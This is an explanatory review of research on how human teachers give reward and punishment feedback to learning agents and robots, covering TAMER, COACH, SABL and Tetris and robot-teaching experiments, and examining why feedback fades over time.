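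MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. The test statistic for the group that saw three alright trips (Z = −3.15) would require at least about a dozen people, but the group could have been larger.

Participants set the slider after every step, so the experiment measured the sign and size of feedback but not how often people choose to give it. Applying its results to the decline in feedback frequency therefore requires an inference, which relies on a quantity called the advantage.

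### Why good teaching makes feedback fade

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in the same state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is again the expected return from taking action a in state s, here assuming that the learner follows its usual policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return from following that policy from the start, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the learner takes each action.

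Suppose a state offers a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. If the learner picks the good action half the time, V is 0.5 and the good action's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows how these values change as the learner improves. The last column is the average size of the feedback per action, ignoring its sign, from a teacher whose signals equal the advantage.

| Share of good choices | V | Advantage of the good action | Advantage of the bad action | Average size of feedback per action |
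|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | −1 (never taken) | 0 |

This teacher gradually stops giving feedback because the teaching has worked. Praise shrinks first, while criticism of each mistake gets stronger as mistakes become rarer. This pattern can distinguish the teacher from a bored one, who would probably ignore more of the learner's mistakes as well as more of its successes.

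Behaviour analysts, who study how reward and punishment shape behaviour, teach trainers to do this deliberately, gradually reducing praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy "diminishing returns". It saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a training phase separate from the one in which the learner just does its job.

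The dog experiment only partly supports this account. A dog that has always taken the detour has an advantage of 0 when it takes the detour again, so a teacher who followed the formula would give no feedback. The formula also predicts the most criticism for the dog that had got worse. Instead, the participants who saw three alright trips gave the harshest average rating of the three groups. The experiment shows that people reward improvement, but not that their signals equal the advantage.

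That matters when a learner stops improving while it is still mediocre. The formula predicts that its teacher will stop giving feedback, but these participants kept punishing, at least over three short trips. The people who trained Tetris agents in 2009 did stop once they thought their agents could get no better, so perhaps people criticize a stuck learner for a while and then stop.

Teachers may also switch to another kind of signal. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* found that people teaching social norms to a simulated robot used both instructions and evaluative feedback, and chose between them based on how expert the robot seemed and how its learning was going. Counting only approvals and disapprovals would miss this switch.

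### COACH, a learner built for fading praise

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning program, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), for teachers whose feedback depends on the learner's current policy. An ordinary actor-critic program has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates after each action how much better or worse things went than expected. On average, that estimate equals the advantage. A person whose feedback follows the advantage can therefore replace the critic, so COACH keeps only the actor.

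After each action, COACH changes the numbers θ that define its policy:

change in θ = step size × *f* × (gradient of π(s,a)) ÷ π(s,a)

Here *f* is the feedback, π(s,a) is the probability that the learner takes action *a* in state *s*, and the gradient is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the learner getting more feedback on the actions it takes more often. If the feedback matches the advantage, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

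TAMER goes wrong when praise shrinks, because it predicts the size of the signal. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still when it saw a pink ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

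Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts feedback of 8 for staying and 5 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying gives an error of 1 − 8 = −7. If the program corrects half the error, its prediction for staying falls to 4.5, below 5, so the robot drives forward. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes staying more likely.

A TAMER agent keeps its predictions when its teacher stops giving feedback altogether, but it can unlearn earlier lessons if the teacher keeps responding with weaker praise.

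In a simulated grid world, each program did best with the kind of teacher it was designed for. When the feedback equalled the learner's exact advantage, COACH learned best, and TAMER did not improve at all in 29% of runs. When the simulated teacher gave +1 for every correct action, however well the learner was doing, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Real people in the dog experiment matched neither teacher exactly, so the simulation cannot show which program would suit them better.

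The robot trials are also limited as evidence about ordinary teachers, because the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and tapered the rewards on purpose. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following the ball, in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trials show that a learner can cope with feedback that fades in this way, but not that untrained people would give it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy.

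### Four teaching strategies

COACH and TAMER learn nothing from an action the teacher ignores. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that silence can be as informative as explicit feedback, because teachers follow different strategies. Some dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude it made a mistake. If a trainer only punishes, silence means the dog acted correctly.

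To see which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues put a game online in which a rat approached from one of 12 points around the screen every two seconds and a cartoon dog ran up, down, left or right. Participants tried to teach the dog to run towards the rat by rewarding it, punishing it or not responding. About a hundred volunteers from a university and online dog-training communities completed at least one session (the paper gives 105 in one place, but its totals for the two studies add up to 97). The researchers also ran the game on Mechanical Turk, with a bonus for teaching the task to 90% accuracy.

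The researchers sorted sessions by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the wrong ones. The table counts sessions, and one person could complete several. The Mechanical Turk column combines their first three studies there, in which the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Strategy | Response to correct actions | Response to wrong actions | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
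|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The two groups differ partly because of who took part. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to focus on rewards. Loftin and colleagues also dropped the Mechanical Turk sessions in which the learner never got half of its moves right, which probably removed some of the least engaged teachers.

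Later versions of the game displayed the percentage of the learner's policy that was correct, or made the dog cry when the teacher punished it. Loftin and colleagues conclude that both changes made people more likely to focus on rewards, but their tests found no significant difference. With the smaller of two bonuses, 8% of sessions with the accuracy display were reward-focused, compared with 14% without it. The researchers report the mix of strategies but not how many feedback signals teachers gave, so it is unclear whether the display made people teach more.

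Volunteers showed little sign of giving less feedback as training went on. Loftin and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each volunteer session. In the first study, the strategy stayed the same in 122 of 144 sessions (85%), and the most common change, in 10 sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. Across both volunteer studies, only three sessions became inactive in the second half.

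This is a coarse test of whether feedback falls, because a teacher who goes from answering 95% of actions to 55% still counts as balanced. Teachers could also leave when they liked. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), they were told to stop once the dog had learned the task well enough or seemed unable to learn more. As in Sophie's Kitchen, a satisfied teacher was more likely to end the session than to stay without giving feedback.

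### Learning from silence

Loftin and colleagues built a program, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), to use this information. For each situation, it stores the probability that each possible action is the one the teacher wants. It also requires the rates at which the teacher stays silent after correct actions and after wrong ones. After each response, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely that response would be if that action were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

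Suppose that a reward-focused teacher stays silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, with the teacher's own slips included in those rates. Silence is then nine times as likely after a wrong action, so it favours "wrong" by nine to one. Say the dog has four directions to choose from, each with a probability of 25%. It runs left and the teacher does nothing:

1. For left, SABL multiplies 25% by 0.1, which gives 2.5%.
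2. For each of the other three directions, it multiplies 25% by 0.9, which gives 22.5%.
3. The four numbers add up to 70%, so it divides each by 0.7. Left falls to about 4%, and each of the others rises to about 32%.

After one silence, SABL has almost ruled out left. If the teacher were silent equally often after correct and wrong actions, each probability would shrink by the same factor and the rescaling would restore it, so SABL would learn nothing from silence.

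SABL needs to know the strategy in advance, which a designer seldom does. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates it during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown which action is right in some situations, the program can check how often the teacher was silent after right and wrong actions there, and apply the result elsewhere. It alternates between estimating the strategy and the policy until the policy stops changing. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

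α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences)

where all three counts are for that action. The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if silence seems to follow correct actions, negative if it seems to follow wrong ones, and zero if silence has no meaning.

In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a program that ignored silence, as TAMER does, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero reward, as Cobot did. This version of SABL assumed a balanced teacher and therefore also ignored silence, so its lead must have come from how it handled explicit signals. The second study is a better test of learning from silence. In it, I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Most of the teachers in that study had trained dogs and focused on rewards, so their silences were unusually informative.

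Other teachers' silences may mean something different. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge videos of Pac-Man games. On average, they gave no feedback on 30% of the moves. A learner trained on their judgments did best when it counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the moves in the videos were better than random, and a learner that counted every move as good also did better than one that counted every move as bad. Treating silence as approval may therefore have worked because most of the moves were good, regardless of what the teachers meant.

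### When silence means that the teacher is bored

The SABL model assumes that a teacher's rates of silence stay the same throughout a session, and Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model changes in strategy. Two of their participants described changes that altered what their silence meant: one came to reward correct actions only at random, and the other ignored early mistakes but punished later ones.

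Loftin and colleagues' model can be used to work out the effect of boredom, though they did not test it. If the reward-focused teacher from the example gets bored and gives only a fifth as many signals, the teacher is silent after 82% of correct actions and 98% of wrong ones. Silence then favours "wrong" by only 1.2 to one, but SABL still treats it as favouring "wrong" by nine to one.

Suppose the learner has two possible moves, and earlier rewards have made it 99% sure of the correct one, which is odds of 99 to 1. Each silence after that move divides the odds by nine, so they fall to 11 to 1, then to about 1.2 to 1, and after a third silence to about 1 to 7. The learner then switches to the wrong move. An attentive teacher would be silent after three correct moves in a row only once in a thousand times, but the bored teacher does this 55% of the time. If the bored teacher also ignores the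 wrong move, the odds shift back towards the correct one, and the learner can go on alternating between the two.

When a teacher who mainly punishes gets bored and gives less feedback, the opposite problem occurs. The program treats each silence as approval, so it becomes more certain of whatever it is already doing, including its mistakes. This problem is harder to notice because the program's behaviour does not change.

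I-SABL adapts to the teacher, but it can draw the wrong conclusion because it pools the whole session. Suppose a teacher responds to all of the first 50 actions, half of them correct, then gets bored and ignores the next 50, all correct. The teacher has now been silent after 50 of 75 correct actions and none of the 25 wrong ones, so the program will infer that this teacher punishes mistakes and stays silent when satisfied. If a rat then appears from a new direction and the dog runs the wrong way, the program will count the bored teacher's silence as evidence that the dog was right.

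## Physical robots: mistakes, task difficulty and repeated sessions

Teachers have far fewer actions to respond to with a physical robot than with a Tetris agent. In a sorting task in Suay's (2016) thesis on robot learning, a humanoid robot took 9.8 seconds per action on average, so half an hour of teaching covered only about 200 actions. Researchers who study people teaching robots have mostly asked what kind of feedback people give, not how often. Some also require a response to every action, so teachers cannot give feedback less often.

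### How a robot's mistakes change the feedback

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied a robot's mistakes. They showed each participant six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the arm correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In the other four, it added dishwasher pods, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes or spilled onion outside the bowl.

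The participants were paid volunteers on the website Prolific. For each video, 32 of them chose between judging the robot ("good" or "bad") and giving it an instruction, such as "move to left" or "close gripper". Another 30 typed whatever they liked. Everyone marked the part of the video their feedback applied to, then rated how well the robot had done.

The people who chose between judging and instructing spent longer on the videos with mistakes (p < 0.001), marked a shorter stretch of video, and gave instructions more often. People rated the dishwasher pods as the worst mistake and gave more plain "bad" signals for it than for the other mistakes. One participant explained that the robot seemed not to know a concept, which is hard to teach through a series of movements.

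The people who typed their feedback wrote longer comments about mistakes but did not take significantly longer to give them (p = 0.67). Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that people tend to spend more time teaching robots with errors, but only one of the two groups did. Some of that group's extra time may have come from the interface, since picking one of seven instructions probably takes longer than picking one of two judgments.

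Teaching time in that group also rose with the severity of the mistake, though the correlation was weak (0.14). The four mistakes had similar average severity ratings, from 3.8 to 4.3 on a scale where 5 is worst, while the two correct videos averaged 1.3 and 1.8. The correlation seems to include all six videos, so it may mostly reflect the difference between videos with and without mistakes.

Huang and colleagues required at least one piece of feedback per video and allowed up to five. They measured the time, detail and kind of feedback but not its frequency. The robot arm did not learn during the study, so its teachers could not get bored because it had stopped improving or become satisfied because it had improved.

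*Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), by Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle, comes closer to measuring how often people teach. Participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, people instructed the robot less often as it made fewer inappropriate responses. If the robot improved during the session, people could have instructed it less because they were satisfied with its behavior or because they were bored.

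Teachers who give a robot less instruction may not give it less feedback overall, because they can switch to evaluating it. Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that this choice also depends on how much people have come to trust the robot. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, by Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, participants talked to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down, and what they said varied with its performance history.

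Trust could also reduce feedback when the robot still needs it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) hypothesizes that people who trust a highly competent robot will keep expecting it to recover from a mistake until it is too late to correct it.

When a robot keeps making mistakes, people may help or disengage. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examines people's reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory. People reacted to 98% of the errors. After several errors in a row, they physically stepped in to help in 69% of interactions and disengaged in 46%, for example by looking at their phones or walking away. In some interactions they did both. These percentages could come from as few as 13 interactions, and the people had not been asked to teach, so the study only suggests how a teacher might react.

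### When the teacher cannot see progress

In one of Suay's experiments, some teachers stopped giving rewards because the robot did not seem to be learning. Suay had 31 people teach a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to clear crawling toy bugs off a table. The robot had to sweep a bug towards itself, pick it up or wait, depending on the situation. Each person used three teaching methods for ten minutes each, one of which combined reward and guidance, as in Sophie's Kitchen.

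With this method, many people saw no improvement until the end. Suay reports that this led some of them to stop rewarding the robot or to change how they rewarded it, but does not say how many. Nobody ended a session early, although they were allowed to. The robot's performance changed during training, but Suay did not deliberately vary it, so the evidence that the lack of visible progress changed people's feedback is Suay's own observation.

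Those who gave up had good reason to be discouraged, since even the best-taught robots had learned the right action in only about 22% of situations. The number of rewards a person gave had a correlation of 0.35 with the robot's final accuracy. That correlation explains about 12% of the variation in accuracy (0.35 squared), whereas Suay takes it to mean that extra rewards were about 35% responsible for the increase.

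People may give a robot more examples when it shows that it doesn't understand. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) describes an experiment that varied what a learner could learn and whether it showed what it had understood. One version lacked a feature it needed to learn the teacher's rule. People gave this version significantly more examples when it showed its understanding than when it did not, and they kept teaching until they realized that it could not learn the rule.

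The two results are compatible if people keep teaching as long as they think it might help. Suay's teachers could see that the robot was doing badly but perhaps not what it had misunderstood, so they had little idea what to do next.

People can also stop teaching after they are told it is going well. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), teachers received feedback on how their teaching was going. For one group, this feedback took account of what the teacher had intended the robot to learn, and for the other it was based on performance. After the first round of positive feedback, 54% of the first group and 47% of the second went on to teach more. By the fifth round, the shares had fallen to 29% and 26.5%.

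Satisfied teachers would show this decline, but each round of good news also came later in the session, so tiredness or boredom could have caused it. The researchers varied the type of feedback by design, while time and good news increased together.

To separate these causes, researchers need a robot that learns while people teach it, so that the teachers can respond to its progress. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) write in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that it is still unclear how linking teaching and learning in this way affects the quality of the teaching and people's view of it.

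### Harder tasks take longer to teach

Suay and Sonia Chernova deliberately varied a task's difficulty in a 2011 experiment, which is also a chapter of Suay's thesis. The Nao had to sort magnetic objects into two cups, plain objects in one and patterned objects in the other. The researchers kept the sorting task the same but changed how the robot described each object.

In the easy version, a single feature told the robot whether an object was plain or patterned, which gave 360 states. In the hard version, the robot used four rough measurements, such as smoothness and apparent size, which gave 6,480 states. A plain green magnet and a plain yellow one now looked different to the robot, and it had to learn separately that they belonged together. In half the trials, the teacher could also guide the robot by clicking on an area to narrow its choice of action.

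| Possible states | Guidance | Actions needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | Yes | 82 | 14 minutes |
| 360 | No | 135 | 18 minutes |
| 6,480 | Yes | 201 | 31 minutes |
| 6,480 | No | 367 | 55 minutes |

Each row is the average of three trials. With 18 times as many states, the robot needed only about two and a half times as many actions because it encountered few of the states, 69 on average in the slowest condition.

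The share of actions that received feedback fell during training, but this is not evidence of how people behave, because Suay was the only teacher and followed a fixed rule. Suay responded to each of the first 20 actions, then only to mistakes and the five actions after each one. Under this rule, feedback had to fall as the robot improved.

Difficulty hardly changed the frequency of guidance under this rule. Suay gave 44 guidance messages over 82 actions in the easy version and about 114 over 201 actions in the hard one, or 0.54 and 0.57 per action. The harder task needed more guidance in total because it took longer. Ordinary teachers might behave differently, since they don't have to stay for 55 minutes or respond to every mistake.

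A task can also be hard for the teacher. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a physical robot's attempts at Set, a card game in which a player looks for three cards that fit together. Each participant first tried to solve a board and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. The robot then attempted the same board, and the participant scored each attempt from 1 to 10.

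The difficulty ratings did not correlate with the scores (r = 0.01, p = 0.65). But participants saw the correct answer before the robot played, so a board that was hard to solve was not necessarily hard to judge. They also had to score every attempt, and the robot's moves were fixed in advance. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that difficulty does not make people harsher or more lenient, but it did not measure how often they would choose to respond.

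Robot studies provide almost no evidence that task difficulty itself changes how often people give feedback. A proper test would randomly assign people to an easy or a hard task and let them choose whether to give feedback. The learners would also need to make similar mistakes in both tasks, because otherwise the people with the harder task would also be teaching a worse learner.

### Five sessions with the same robot

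People may respond differently when they teach the same robot repeatedly. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), 40 university students each taught a Fetch, a wheeled, one-armed robot, in five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. In each session, they taught it to recognize five new household objects by putting each one in front of the camera, typing its name on a tablet and saving images of it. Then they tested the robot by asking it to point to objects on the table.

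Ayub and colleagues randomly assigned half of the students to a robot that kept a record of the objects from earlier sessions. The other half had a robot that trained only on the current session's images, so it forgot the older objects. The table shows the share of tested objects that each version found.

| Session | Robot that remembered | Robot that forgot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 52% |
| 2 | 54% | 29% |
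| 3 | 54% | 22% |
| 4 | 53% | 24% |
| 5 | 55% | 26% |

Ayub and colleagues measured teaching effort by the number of images per object, the number of rounds of teaching in a session, and how often people retaught an object that the robot had just got wrong. None of these changed significantly from session to session, although the change in the number of images was close to significant (p = 0.056). The robot's memory had no significant overall effect on any of them either.

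The exception was the 16 students who had programmed robots before, whom the researchers call experts. Experts with a forgetful robot showed it about 9 images per object in the fourth session and 11.5 in the fifth, compared with 3.7 and 3.1 for non-experts with the same kind of robot. The researchers suggest that the experts were trying to make up for the robot's poor performance. These figures cover only some of the 16 experts, because the others taught the robot that remembered.

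The experts' extra effort did not make their robots significantly more accurate than the non-experts'. More images of the current objects could not have helped a forgetful robot to remember older ones. Reteaching the older objects might have helped, but only 6 of the 40 students ever did this. (The paper's discussion section gives this figure as 45%, which matches instead the 18 students who retaught an object from the current session.)

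These students therefore showed no general loss of interest over five sessions, even when their robots got worse. Several features of the study may have kept them teaching. According to the companion paper, *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), the researchers asked the students to treat the robot as their own household robot and to teach it 25 objects over the five days, which set a minimum amount of teaching. The objects were new in each session, and from the third session on students could bring up to two of their own.

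The robot that remembered did not become more accurate either, so the study could not test whether people teach less once a robot becomes good at its task. Naming objects also differs from evaluative feedback, because a teacher who stops naming them leaves the task unfinished.

### Fatigue

Some recent studies of feedback to robots measure how demanding it is for the teacher. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more feedback helps the robot learn but takes more effort to give. Researchers can measure the amount of feedback by counting signals or timing each request, and effort by the teacher's mental workload.

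*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) measured people's workload as they told an assistive robot how to behave. They gave their preferences through a questionnaire, comparisons between pairs of robot settings, and comments in their own words. The researchers stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then people had completed only about 41, with a spread of 2, and the researchers describe their fatigue as severe.

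This is evidence that repetitive judgments tire people within half an hour, but not that they respond less as they tire. The comparisons took an average of 44 seconds each, but that average does not show whether people slowed down over the session.

Fatigue can also carry over from one method to the next. One participant was still so tired from the comparisons during the next method that their ratings skewed the group's workload scores. The same could have happened to Suay's 31 teachers, who used three methods in a row. Suay varied the order, which spreads any tiredness across the methods but doesn't separate it from each person's other reasons for giving fewer rewards.

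## Tetris in the laboratory, with an agent that plays worse when feedback drops

In two experiments published in 2012, Knox and colleagues had undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin train TAMER agents to play Tetris. In the critique experiment, they varied whether people knew they were teaching. In the feedback-frequency experiment, they programmed some agents to choose worse moves when the teacher's feedback decreased. These agents played worse by design, unlike Suay's robot, which had discouraged some of its teachers by failing to improve.

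### Teaching an agent or critiquing a recording

In the critique experiment, 27 people knew that the agent was learning from their feedback. Another 30 believed they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning, although their key presses also trained an agent.

The researchers' leading prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. They would cut their feedback sharply once the agent seemed to play reasonably well, and their TAMER agents would then stop improving. Critics, who didn't know they were teaching, might go on judging every move. If the critics had trained better agents, designers would have had a reason to trick people into teaching. Some of the researchers expected the opposite, because people who know they are teaching might pay more attention.

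Neither prediction came true. Over nine blocks of 80 time steps, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback (p > 0.60) or in how well their agents played when tested offline (p > 0.33).

A result that is not significant may just mean that the experiment was too small, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factors were 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance, so the data were more than four times as probable under the hypothesis that the groups did not differ as under the hypothesis that they did. Researchers usually count anything above 3 as substantial evidence.

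The answer depends on what "did differ" means. Knox and colleagues used the standard setting, which assumes that a difference, if there is one, has an even chance of being larger than one standard deviation, a very large effect. By the same formula, groups of 27 and 30 with identical averages would score only about 5, so these results are close to the strongest support for "no difference" that the experiment could have given. They count against the dramatic drop that the researchers had predicted, but they don't exclude a modest one, because groups of this size leave a margin of error of about half a standard deviation either way.

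The result also gives little evidence about whether feedback fell. Knox and colleagues compared the groups with each other and report no test of whether feedback changed over time within either group. If the teachers slowed down because they were satisfied and the critics slowed down just as much because they were bored, the comparison would have come out the same.

In both groups and in every group of the later experiment, people did reliably give more positive than negative reward, as Thomaz had found in Sophie's Kitchen.

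### How instructions change the feedback rate

People in the critique experiment gave feedback very often, which may have left little room for satisficing to appear. The instructions probably contributed to this. They read, "If it has made a good move, press ...", with a matching sentence for bad moves. A teacher who followed them would have judged each move on its own and kept pressing even when satisfied with the agent's play.

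For the feedback-frequency experiment, Knox and colleagues changed the wording to "If you feel it is necessary to reward it, press ...", and likewise for punishment. They wanted people to start at a lower rate and have more freedom to set their own. The group whose agent behaved just like the one in the critique experiment gave feedback less often than the earlier teachers had, which Knox and colleagues credit to the new wording. But they compared two separate experiments, with different students and no random assignment between them, and they do not report a test of the difference.

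Cederborg and colleagues have better evidence that the wording of instructions matters, though for how useful feedback is and not how much people give. They had 26 people judge videos of Pac-Man, first with instructions that did not mention silence. Then they told 13 of them that Pac-Man would assume silence meant it had not made a mistake, and the other 13 that it would assume silence meant it could have done better. Both groups judged the same videos again, mirrored so that people would not recognize them. Cederborg and colleagues measured the value of the judgments by the average score, over 1,000 games, of a learner that used them.

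| What the teachers knew about silence | Average score, one board | Average score, another board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher at all | 426 | 354 |
| Nothing | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |
| Silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |

When the teachers believed that silence meant approval, their judgments lost almost half of their benefit on one board and about 70% on the other. Practice or tiredness cannot easily explain this, because the other 13 teachers had taught just as much by then and their judgments were as good as before. A plausible reason is that people who think silence counts as praise stop bothering to give praise, which a learner that ignores silence needs. Cederborg and colleagues do not report how often teachers were silent under each set of instructions, so this is a guess.

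*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, also lists instructions among the things that can change the nature of a teacher's feedback. Comparing feedback rates from different laboratories is therefore risky, since part of any difference may come from a single sentence in the instructions.

### An agent that reacts to silence

In the feedback-frequency experiment, all participants knew they were teaching. Knox and colleagues expected teachers to give more feedback to an agent that played worse when their attention slipped. They expected the extra labelled examples to produce a better player.

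They randomly assigned people to three groups:

- **Greedy (19 people).** The agent always made the move with the highest predicted feedback, as TAMER agents normally do.
- **Reactive (30 people).** The agent tended to choose worse moves when its own teacher had recently given less feedback.
- **Yoked (30 people).** The agent chose worse moves in the same way, but according to the recent feedback of a matched teacher in the reactive group.

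The yoked group was needed because the reactive agent both made more bad moves than the greedy one and made them just after its teacher had gone quiet. Bad moves alone might attract feedback, because they give the teacher something to criticize. If a teacher in the reactive group ignores pieces 200 and 201, for example, that teacher's agent is likely to play the next piece badly, and so is the yoked partner's agent, even if the partner has responded to every piece. If bad moves attract feedback whatever their timing, both groups should give more feedback than the greedy group. If the timing trains the teacher to pay attention, the reactive group should give the most.

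The agent measured feedback with a recency-weighted frequency, which counts recent steps more heavily. The plain share of all steps that received feedback would barely change late in a session. The program keeps two running totals, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. At every step it multiplies both by a decay factor of 0.2, then adds 1 to *b*, and adds 1 to *a* only if the teacher gave feedback. The frequency is *a* divided by *b*.

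| Step | Feedback? | *a* | *b* | Frequency (*a*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.2 × 1 + 1 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 1 = 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 | 0.2 × 1.2 + 1 = 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 | 0.2 × 1.24 + 1 = 1.248 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.2 × 0.048 + 1 = 1.01 | 0.2 × 1.248 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.81 |

With a decay of 0.2, the latest step soon makes up 80% of the total weight, the step before it 16%, and all earlier steps the remaining 4%. The measure therefore mostly records whether the teacher responded to the last piece. If a teacher responds to every other piece, the measure swings between about 0.83 and 0.17, even though the feedback frequency is a steady 50%. Knox and colleagues plot an example in which the teacher skips only 6 of the first 40 steps, yet the measure drops sharply several times.

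To choose a move, the agent ranks all possible placements of the piece by predicted feedback and picks out five: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. The long straight piece can land in 17 ways, so its five candidates would be roughly the placements ranked 1, 2, 5, 9 and 17. The agent then draws one of the five at random, with odds that depend on the feedback frequency. A lower frequency generally makes the worse-ranked moves more likely.

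Pressing the disapproval key improves the odds of a good move as much as praise does, because only the presence of feedback matters. A teacher who stops giving feedback, sees a bad move and punishes it will probably see a better move next. The agent seems to have learned from the punishment, but the odds would have improved without any learning.

The rule also counts any lack of feedback as inattention. If a teacher praised the learner less as it improved, the pattern MacGlashan and colleagues described, a reactive agent would get worse just as the teaching started to work.

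### What happened to feedback and to learning

Knox and colleagues write in their introduction that linking bad moves to the teacher's feedback "increases the overall frequency" of feedback, but their results support this only for a selected part of the sample.

In the first comparison, which covered all the teachers over ten blocks of 80 steps, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. The greedy agents learned better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked agents (p = 0.024), and the reactive and yoked agents did not differ significantly from each other. Every saved policy played greedily in the offline tests, so the misbehaving agents scored lower because they had learned less, not because they were still making deliberate mistakes.

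Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis with successful teachers only. This made sense because "misbehaviour" in this experiment means choosing a move that the agent predicts to be worse, and if the agent has learned nothing, the move it ranks lowest may be no worse than the one it ranks highest. The agents' results were also sharply divided. After nine blocks, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100.

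The analysis included only teachers whose agents had consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game, and it excluded the first two blocks. When a reactive or yoked teacher did not meet the line requirement, their matched partner was also excluded. That left 16 greedy, 10 reactive and 10 yoked teachers.

| | All teachers (19, 30 and 30) | Successful teachers (16, 10 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback frequency | No significant differences | Reactive higher than greedy, p < 0.1; reactive higher than yoked, no test reported |
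| Offline performance | Greedy better than reactive (p = 0.015) and yoked (p = 0.024) | No significant differences |

The evidence that misbehaviour raised feedback is weak even among these 36 people, because a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1 misses the usual threshold. Knox and colleagues expected a larger sample to strengthen it. The yoked group was included to compare misbehaviour that depended on the teacher's silence with misbehaviour that did not, but that comparison is between two groups of ten, and the paper reports no test of it.

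Knox and colleagues accept that dropping people because of their agents' results biases the comparison of performance, so they draw conclusions about performance only from the full sample. But it can also bias the comparison of feedback frequency. In an invented example, half of the teachers in every group respond to 95% of pieces and half to 60%, whatever the agent does. Nearly all the greedy agents learn to play, so nearly all their teachers stay in the analysis, and they respond to about 78% of pieces on average. The reactive agents with less attentive teachers make many bad moves, and some never learn to play. Dropping the teachers of those that never learn raises the group's average towards 95%, so misbehaviour appears to have increased feedback even though no teacher gave more.

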